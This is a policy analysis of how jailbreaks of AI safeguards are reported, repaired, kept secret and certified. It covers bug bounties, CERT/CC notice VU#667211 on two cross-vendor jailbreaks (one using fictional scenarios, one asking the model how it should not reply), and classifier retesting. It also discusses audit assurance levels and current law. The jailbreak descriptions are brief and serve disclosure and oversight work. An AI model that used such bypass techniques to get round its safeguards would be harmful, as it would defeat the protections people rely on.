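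Looking for a bypass usually means asking for forbidden content, which breaks the developer's usage policy, so researchers may lose their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields, names the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators as one of the main obstacles to repairing AI flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by two of the same authors (Longpre and Appel, 2025), calls on developers to provide that protection. Anthropic's bounty gives the people it accepts free access to a version of the model for authorised red-teaming, but other researchers still have to judge the risk themselves.

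Evidence of a bypass can also be dangerous or illegal. Someone reporting a software flaw can demonstrate it by opening a harmless program on a test machine, but the proof of a bypass is often the harmful answer itself. For child sexual abuse material, possessing the evidence may be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that few gave guidance on such cases. For weapons, a developer can reduce the danger by choosing the test questions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their biology bounties, and by letting reporters send the technique with the answers removed.

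### Reproducing the finding

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute recommend giving each report a unique identifier and providing tools to copy and share it, so that staff can easily track and reproduce it. Software makers do the same, but they can also ask which version the finder used. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users of a hosted model often cannot see the version, and that nobody can reproduce the problem once the developer has changed the model.

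Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the product or website the reporter used to access it, and the reporter's location. Most forms in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. A long form gives the developer's staff more information but discourages people from reporting.

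Models behave partly at random, so a reviewer may also reject a valid report because the bypass failed when they tried it. If a bypass works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has only a 3% chance of seeing it fail every time. If it works one time in ten, that chance rises to 59%, and the reviewer would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A report should therefore include the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. OpenAI's requirement that an agent hijack work at least half the time makes reports quicker to check, but it excludes attacks that would succeed against one victim in ten.

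Reviewers already struggle with the number of reports about ordinary software. GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes the same burden at other large companies, where poorly researched reports make real flaws harder to identify. Anthropic (2026) required a working demonstration for software flaws and reserved the right to close theoretical or false reports written by AI.

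Reports of bypasses would probably cost more to check, because a specialist has to decide whether a plausible answer about a pathogen is correct. The two UK agencies warned of significant overheads for this kind of work. These costs are a good reason to screen applicants to a biology bounty, but they don't by themselves justify restricting what applicants may say after a repair.

### Notifying other developers: VU#667211

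A bypass often works on several companies' models, so the developer that receives the report may not be the only one affected. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the response to software flaws that affect several companies. It accepts a report, contacts the affected companies, arranges a period of secrecy while they work on repairs, and publishes a notice.

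In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published notice VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), about two bypasses. David Kuzsmar had reported the first, which used fictional scenarios, and Jacob Liddle the second, which began by asking the model how it should not reply. The first affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the second affected all of these except Meta AI. Each technique worked on different services with almost the same wording.

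CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, then responsible for Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days and X only 17.

The notice includes a reply from only one company, DeepSeek. It said the supposed internal information in the example was the model's invention, and called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the system's architecture. It also promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first bypass and "Unknown" for the second. It listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "Unknown" for both, with no statement from any of them. The list of replies has no entry for Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

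CERT/CC's status labels, such as "Not Affected", suit software better than models. A software maker is unaffected if its product does not contain the flaw. DeepSeek accepted that somebody had bypassed its model's restrictions but disagreed that this was a vulnerability. Its service is therefore listed as "Not Affected", even though CERT/CC named it as affected.

The notice is more encouraging about the repairs, reporting that various affected companies provided statements and changed their services. Some may have replied privately, but readers cannot tell which services changed. CERT/CC also does not give model versions, success rates or results from a second test. It rated the bypasses as low severity on their own but warned that their effect across so many services increased the risk. The case shows that one coordinator can alert most of an industry within weeks, but it provides little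 evidence that the alert led to effective repairs.

Without a coordinator, this work falls to the person who found the bypass. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks people to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the weakness. The one formal route between companies is an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum arranged among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies outside the Forum would need another source. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement regularly and publish how much they do, since outsiders currently cannot tell whether a bypass reported to one company reaches the others.

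Governments also need a way to receive reports of bypasses, as the Fable 5 dispute showed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that secrecy agreements explicitly allow researchers to inform government bodies and any other developer whose models the bypass affects.

### Repairing the safeguard and testing it again

Google says it keeps bypasses out of its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. A Gemini user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal complaint. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single answer, and no assurance that anyone would act. Google does accept some attacks on its AI products as security flaws. Its programme covers three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, but Google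 sends content violations elsewhere.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. The evidence partly supports each side. In 2025, Anthropic retrained a classifier in under an hour and sharply reduced the success of later attacks, but the AI Security Institute kept finding new bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's repairs. A developer can often block a reported technique quickly, while the general weakness may take years to fix. Google's argument is therefore a good reason not to promise a complete repair by a fixed date, but a poor reason to refuse a detailed report, which would help with both the quick repair and the long-term fix.

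After a repair, a software maker reruns the old exploit and checks that the product's normal functions still work. Someone testing a repaired classifier needs a broader version of both checks. Repeating the reported prompt proves very little, because the developer may have trained the classifier on it. The tester should also try variations the developer did not use in training, including other wordings, subjects and languages, and ask the person who reported the bypass to try again. To detect over-blocking, the tester needs ordinary requests from people who work in the field, especially requests that resemble the attack.

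A small increase in the rate of false alarms can affect many users. If a hypothetical service handles ten million requests a day, a repair that doubles the share it wrongly blocks from 0.05% to 0.10% adds 5,000 wrongly blocked requests a day. Most of these may come from security teams.

Developers can also limit this damage by applying the stricter classifier only to users who need it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals, with fewer blocks than the public models. Anthropic acknowledges that its public models block most cyber work, and says it is still trying to reduce false alarms in secure coding. With separate levels, it could tighten the public classifier after a report without changing verified defenders' access. But the programme does not help defenders who have not applied or do not qualify.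 None of the bounties in the table rewards people for reporting harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

### Secrecy and publication

One of the strongest reasons to publish a software flaw is to tell customers to install an update, but users of a hosted model don't need to do this. Publishing a bypass can still pressure a slow developer, warn other companies and let the public see how often safeguards fail.

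The agreements for the two biology bounties allow very little of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a bypass, even after Anthropic has repaired it. In its public bounty for software flaws, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing.

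Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that permanent secrecy protects developers' reputations more than it protects the public. It also hides how quickly developers respond and makes it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company. They fear that skilled researchers will stay away from the bounties or publish their bypasses on social media instead.

The case for keeping a bypass secret is strongest before it is repaired. If a universal bypass gives useful help with a biological weapon, publishing it could contribute to many deaths, and nobody could take the information back. Some danger remains after the repair, because a detailed account may help attackers find a variation that the repair missed or use the technique on other companies' models, including open-weight models already downloaded.

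Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. So the dispute is mainly about what researchers may say later, and to whom. The danger of misuse justifies keeping a working prompt secret for a long time, perhaps permanently, but it does not justify stopping researchers from privately warning other affected developers or from telling the public that a serious bypass existed and how long it took to repair.

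They attribute the more open terms of Anthropic's cyber channel to outside pressure after the Fable 5 dispute, not to a lower risk. Pressure probably played a part, since Anthropic opened the channel just after the dispute. But there is also a security reason to treat cyber and biology differently. Defenders can patch a software flaw that a bypassed model finds, whereas protecting a population against a new pathogen may take much longer.

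Secrecy also protects less if other people are likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic will shorten the period before it discloses software flaws from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) that the change applies in 2027, and that Anthropic is making it because AI increases the chance that someone else will find the same flaw. If that chance were 20% each month, it would be 49% over three months.

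This reasoning also applies to bypasses, many of which combine publicly known techniques. It supports repairing them quickly and warning other developers early, but not publishing working prompts after 30 days, because the developer may not have been able to repair the weakness fully by then. A deadline for publishing a general description would put pressure on the developer with much less risk.

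Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is that developers grade bypasses of their own products. Anthropic decides rewards for biology bypasses at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. A low grade also saves the company money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics, let an independent expert hear appeals, and report how often management overrules the expert. A biology rubric that listed every detail of a dangerous answer would itself be hazardous, so developers would have to publish the criteria without the answers.

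The main developments since their August article are larger software bounties, the new Gray Swan contest, expanded access for vetted defenders and Anthropic's shorter software deadlines. None of them changes the secrecy terms of the two biology bounties.

### Proposals for a shared clearing house

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a broader system called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope the developer set for the model. The definition covers bypasses, bias and other failures, many of which fall outside the usual definition of a software vulnerability.

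Reports about AI need a different test, as a comparison with spam filters shows. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use. A repeatable method for getting any email past the filter deserves a response. Similarly, one harmful answer from a model may be a rare error, but a technique that reliably produces such answers reveals a flaw in the safeguard. Some errors, however, are so serious that even a single case deserves a response.

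Under the proposal, the developer first documents what the model should and should not do. That scope can later expand to include common uses the developer did not foresee. An automated process helps reproduce and verify reports, and an independent panel settles disputes. The panel would address the complaint that developers grade themselves, and it has a precedent in software. The Apache Software Foundation handles reports about its own projects first, but someone who reports a flaw can appeal to MITRE.

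FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, mainly helps people deliver reports of flaws. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool ends the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Other reporters fill in at least six fields and up to about 30. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should receive it. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the file.

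The reporting tool can send reports to CERT/CC's coordination platform, among other destinations. CERT/CC's experts review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a notice. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says the tool was still a demonstration at launch and delivered reports to only a few organisations. The tool does not itself check that a bypass works, pay the finder or require a developer to respond.

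Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearing house would verify reporters' identities, grade bypasses on a common rubric, notify affected developers and governments at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that the developers support, and report how many bypasses each model had and how long the repairs took. The clearing house that the US government ordered in June is a separate plan.

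A central body would also carry risks. Longpre and colleagues warn that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is why FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. Every organisation that receives a copy of a report can still leak it. If each of ten recipients had a 2% chance of leaking a bypass, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. A clearing house could reduce this risk by testing the technique on each company's model and sending the working prompt only to the companies whose models fail.

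The clearing house's independence would also depend on how the developers paid for it. If a company could withdraw its money after an unfavourable grade, the clearing house would have much the same conflict of interest as the company's own reviewers. Fixed contributions agreed several years in advance would reduce that conflict.

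## Certifying safeguards

A bank that wants to give its staff a leading AI model cannot first spend hundreds of hours attacking it, so it has to rely on someone else's tests. Developers themselves still choose many of those tests, grade the bypasses and announce the repairs. A certificate would let the bank rely partly on an outside body instead. A useful certificate must state what that body examined, against which requirement, how closely, and for how long the result holds. Governments have issued such certificates for ordinary computer products since the 1990s.

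### How the Common Criteria certify a product

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The certificate covers a "target of evaluation", meaning one version of the product in one configuration. The requirements usually come from a protection profile, which governments, buyers or industry groups write for a whole class of products. The profile lists the threats, the security functions that must counter them, and the assumptions about where and how people will use the product. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, shows how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

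A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that a product was examined more closely, not that it is more secure. In 2002, Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 with a particular service pack and one named update installed. The protection profile assumed that users were not hostile and that attempts to break in would be accidental or casual. The certificate could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well Windows would withstand determined attackers on the internet.

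The laboratory also attacks the product and rates each successful attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it required. If any attack totals 9 points or fewer, the product fails even the lowest grade of resistance. A product with an attack that totals 10 to 13 points can still earn the lowest grade, but the highest grade requires every workable attack to total at least 25.

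Suppose a laboratory used this scale to rate one of the AI Security Institute's bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours' work would score 0, expert skill 6, and ordinary equipment 0. The testers also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policy. Classing that knowledge as "restricted" would add 3 points, and the model would fail with a total of 9. Classing it as "sensitive" would add 7, and the total of 13 would meet the lowest grade. The scale treats sensitive knowledge as equivalent to between one and two months' work. A certifier would need some such conversion, but nobody has measured whether this one holds for language models.

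Common Criteria certificates normally last five years. A maker that changes a certified product analyses how the change affects security. The certification body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, while a major one requires a new evaluation.

### Where the model strains

The target of evaluation for an AI safeguard includes far more than the model, so a certificate would have to identify the model version, the classifiers and their thresholds, the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can use, the rules for monitoring accounts, and the access tier. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share a model, but a certificate for one would provide almost no evidence about the other.

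Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four ways in which a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole:

- An auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier one, such as a preview version for partners.
- The developer changes a filter, a tool or the routing between models after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, for example when an agent splits a harmful project into innocent-looking steps.
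- The public service is secure but the model's weights are not, so a thief can run a copy without the classifiers.

The second problem is the hardest to fit into the Common Criteria. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. If an evaluation took six weeks, the certified classifier would be about 42 versions old when the certificate was issued. Forbidding changes would be worse, because the developer could not block newly reported bypasses.

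A certifier could instead approve a range of permitted changes and a test that every new version must pass. Suppose the certifier draws 500 attacks each day from a large private collection. The certified classifier lets 1% through, or five on average, and the certifier suspends the certificate if 12 or more succeed. If the trials are independent, chance alone would cause about two suspensions a year. If a bad update tripled the rate to 3%, the first day's test would detect it about 82% of the time. Such a test can find accidental damage quickly, but it cannot show that the safeguards resist attacks missing from the collection.

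New attack techniques can also make a product easier to break even when its developer changes nothing. This happens with ordinary software too, when someone discovers a flaw that the testing laboratory missed. But a published bypass for an AI safeguard can immediately reduce the effort of an attack to almost nothing. An AI certificate therefore has to lapse in response to outside events as well as changes to the product. Five years is far too long a validity period for a statement about how hard a safeguard is to break.

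There is also no accepted protection profile for AI misuse. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard covers one set of fixed attacks, and GovAI's safeguard levels are only a rough outline. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, also notes that developers have no agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk. Without a protection profile, a laboratory can measure a safeguard but has no shared standard for passing or failing it.

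### Certifying a process, certifying a result and auditing a claim

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, check that they operate, and correct problems. The organisation also keeps a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it left any out. A certification body examines the management system and normally returns each year during a three-year cycle.

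An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has an orderly way of making decisions about AI. The standard doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or require a certain number of hours of red-teaming. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certification, but that could not have settled the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, which was about what one technique could get that product to do.

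When a laboratory certifies a tested result, it states that a particular configuration met a particular requirement, such as keeping a skilled team from finding a universal bypass within a set number of hours. The result gives little evidence about whether the company will respond well to the next bypass.

An audit of claims checks whether what a company has told others is true. If a developer reports that it retrains its classifier within a day of each confirmed bypass, the auditor checks the records, interviews staff and perhaps submits a test report. The claim may be true even if the retrained classifier is weak, so readers of the audit still have to decide whether what the company promised was good enough.

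These kinds of evidence can support one another. MLCommons designed its jailbreak benchmark to provide records for an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, including test configurations, logs and evidence for the Statement of Applicability. But it warned that version 0.5's grader was not accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. The grader's false-safe rate was 17.1% and its false-unsafe rate was 29.7%. If these are shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe responses, a system that answered safely 90% of the time would score only about 65%. MLCommons planned a more accurate grader for version 1.0. Until a grader's errors are much smaller than the margin between passing and failing, certifiers can use its scores in a risk review but should not base a certificate on them.

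### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would check a company's claims about safety and security, then compare its systems with its own policies, the law and good practice. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. As with the Common Criteria, a high level does not mean that the product is secure, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

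| Level | Typical length and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off; limited internal information | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to reveal; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial inside access; the option to remove all safeguards; logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples examined; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
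| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring, collusion or compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen; unknown flaws in cryptography |

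At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's descriptions of its own practices, which is enough to find glaring failures, such as a filter that does not work as documented. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's own evaluations, and checks statistically that the model under test is the one customers receive. This last check matters because a configuration problem can leave testers unable to verify the final safeguards, as happened with GPT-5.5.

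Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on tools that did not yet exist and might not be ready until 2027, even with early investment. They acknowledge that their cost figures are loose estimates.

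One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company rather than just one product. This is sensible for judging a developer's overall risk, but a bank choosing a chatbot may still need a narrower assessment of the service it is buying. A product certificate can provide this if it lists the parts of the company that nobody examined.

Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on. After a material change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. They would have faster-changing elements checked more often: perhaps governance yearly, technical decisions after each release or serious incident, and settings and model behaviour continuously. There is no consensus yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material.

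### What the law requires in December 2026

Neither the European Union, the US government, California nor New York certifies AI safeguards.

| Regime | Must developers test safeguards? | Who tests? | Bar | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, through adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | The developer; under the Code, usually outside evaluators too | No common pass mark | Fines; possible restriction or recall |
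| US executive order of 2 June | No | Federal agencies assess cyber capability if developers take part | Classified threshold for capability, not for safeguards | None for declining to take part |
| California's SB 53 | No specific test; large developers must publish and follow their own framework | The developer; it must disclose the role of any outside evaluators | The developer's own | Up to $1 million per violation |
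| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly as in California, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer's own | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest duty to test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

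The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further and calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to bypass them or to undo them by retraining the model. It also calls for independent outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. But each signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance with the Act, but no outside body certifies the safeguards.

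Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model, either directly or through independent experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act's CE mark applies to high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, and does not certify the safeguards of a general-purpose model.

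The US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, but it doesn't require any test of safeguards. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

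The order's clearing house deals with software vulnerabilities. The Treasury leads the work with other agencies, and companies take part voluntarily. The clearing house coordinates searches for flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches. Someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's software by using a model whose safeguards have been bypassed could report the flaw to the clearing house, but the order doesn't provide a way to report the bypass.

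The order doesn't name CAISI either, but it gives a consulting role to the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, which houses CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the government might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which rest on voluntary agreements with developers. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is the right way to measure the capabilities that a safeguard is meant to block, but it doesn't test the safeguard itself.

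CAISI sometimes tests safeguards, as it did with Fable 5. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to new safeguards and to provide repaired ones for independent testing. These commitments come from one company, which itself says that common rules should be written into strong regulation.

CAISI has limited capacity to take on such work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre, recently renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Unpublished results may help the government, but buyers cannot use them. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

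The framework that followed the order is also secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to show it only to companies that might take part. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing hacking tests would help developers prepare for them and might help attackers. The government could still publish who runs the tests, how it settles disputes and what a passing result means.

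In September, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, though one of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report bypasses, hacks and other problems. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may also let the industry create a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could write the missing protection profile, though its members would then be setting the requirements for their own products.

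California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, then follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part. A company can be penalised for not providing the strong safeguards it promised, but it may comply by promising weaker ones. Companies would generally not have to report a safeguard bypass that has harmed nobody.

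New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes much the same approach and is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Congress could override both laws. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

Only one of these governments is known to have forced a leading model off the market because its safeguards were bypassed. It used export controls, which contained no test for the developer to pass. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal with no legal force, describes something closer to certification. Federal agencies would publish hazard levels within six months, with matching safeguards for each level, and federal examiners based inside the companies would check the safeguards.

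### A certificate for an invented model

The following certificate shows how much detail a buyer would need. The laboratory, model and standard are all fictional.

> Kestrel Laboratory certifies that Harbour 3.2, a public chat and coding service, meets the Cyber Misuse Profile for attackers without security training who have up to $30,000. The certificate covers the service running on the developer's own servers with model build 14 and cyber classifier 41, or any later classifier version that passes the daily check. Eight experienced testers attacked this configuration for 600 hours between 2 and 27 November 2026. They saw the classifiers' decisions and used an unguarded copy for comparison, and the developer did not ban their accounts. None found a technique that achieved at least half the unguarded copy's score on 15 or more of the profile's 20 tasks. One technique achieved this on four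 tasks; the developer blocked it, and 60 new variations then failed. The service wrongly blocked 90 of 5,000 harmless requests from security professionals, or 1.8%, against a limit of 3%. Kestrel relied on the developer's own description of its account monitoring. A fund supported by all participating developers paid for the work. The certificate excludes biology, vetted security accounts, retrained models and partners' cloud services. It expires on 1 March 2027.

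Any of these events would suspend it:

- The developer changes the underlying model, gives it new tools, or moves a classifier threshold outside the approved range.
- A new classifier fails the daily check or wrongly blocks more than 3% of the harmless requests.
- Anyone demonstrates a bypass that meets the profile's definition of universal, even if the product has not changed.
- Someone steals or publishes the model's weights.
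- The developer stops monitoring accounts or weakens it materially.
- New evidence shows that the unguarded model is much more capable than the testers believed.
- Kestrel learns that the developer withheld relevant information or that a tester had an undisclosed financial interest.

The developer would have to report these events within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, and Kestrel would need its own channel for receiving reports of bypasses. Kestrel would lift the suspension only after retesting the repair.

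Publicly suspending a certificate may alert attackers to a bypass that still works. Kestrel could warn customers and the government privately and allow a few days for a repair before updating the public register. The delay would have to be short, since buyers would meanwhile be relying on a certificate that Kestrel knew was wrong.

Even if testers find no universal bypass in 600 hours, the rule of three implies that similar work could still turn up an average of one every 200 hours. Requiring such a result is nonetheless demanding by current standards. Judging by the AI Security Institute's findings, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed this test before launch.

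This certificate would be close to AAL-1 in Brundage and colleagues' terms, because Kestrel accepted the account monitoring without checking it. An auditor at AAL-2 would examine monitoring records and interview the staff who act on them.

### Objections to certification

Buyers may read "certified" as "safe" and stop asking questions. The Windows 2000 certificate illustrates this risk, and the fictional certificate contains more qualifications than most buyers will read. A public register could help by showing the covered product, the class of attacker, the assurance level and the expiry date on one line. A certifier could also require companies to include that line when they advertise the result. Some people would still misunderstand the certificate, but buyers already rely on developers' own assurances, which usually have no expiry date.

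Developers may also train their safeguards to pass the certification test. A classifier that has learned the certifier's examples could score well but fail against slightly different attacks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and work where the company cannot observe the tests. They also want to keep open-ended red-teaming alongside standard procedures. Private test items slow this kind of gaming, although the certifier has to replace them as they leak.

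Small developers have a stronger complaint about cost. A company with $5 million in annual revenue that released four models a year would spend between $1.2 million and $2.4 million on separate AAL-1 audits, or 24% to 48% of its revenue. For a company at California's $500 million threshold, a single $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2% of revenue. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were already unhappy with the federal framework, even though it is voluntary.

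Exempting low-revenue companies from safeguard certification would work only for models that give attackers little new capability. A small company can release a dangerous model, especially if it builds on someone else's open weights. A fairer rule would start with a cheap capability test and require an expensive safeguard test only if the model could give attackers new capabilities. Public funds or a levy on larger developers could pay for the safeguard test when a small company needs one. An open-weight model would need a different certificate, based on what it can do after attackers have removed its refusals.

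Certification does not stop an attacker from choosing an uncertified model. If that model is equally capable, the certificate protects almost nobody from misuse, and the attackers the NCSC described were already using cheap open models. Certification is more valuable while certified models can do things that others cannot. That period may last only months, so a certifier that takes a year to approve a product would miss most of the benefit. A purely voluntary scheme can also miss the models that most need scrutiny, because the developer with the poorest safeguards can decline to apply.

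The hardest problem to solve is that evaluators depend for income on the companies they evaluate. A testing laboratory that gives its largest customer a failing result may lose the next contract, even if payment doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require them to disclose other interests, and limit the share of an auditing firm's revenue that can come from one client. Other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15%, but an AI auditor may have only a handful of possible clients, which would make such a limit hard to meet. Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

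Government funding makes evaluators depend on the government instead of developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, since their funding agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would reduce commercial pressure but not political pressure, which critics fear at CAISSI.

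A shared fund with fixed contributions, laboratories assigned by an independent board, and occasional repeat tests by a second laboratory would limit both kinds of pressure. Repeat tests are probably the most useful of these, because if a second team broke a newly certified product in an afternoon, the public would have reason to doubt the first laboratory's work as well as the product.
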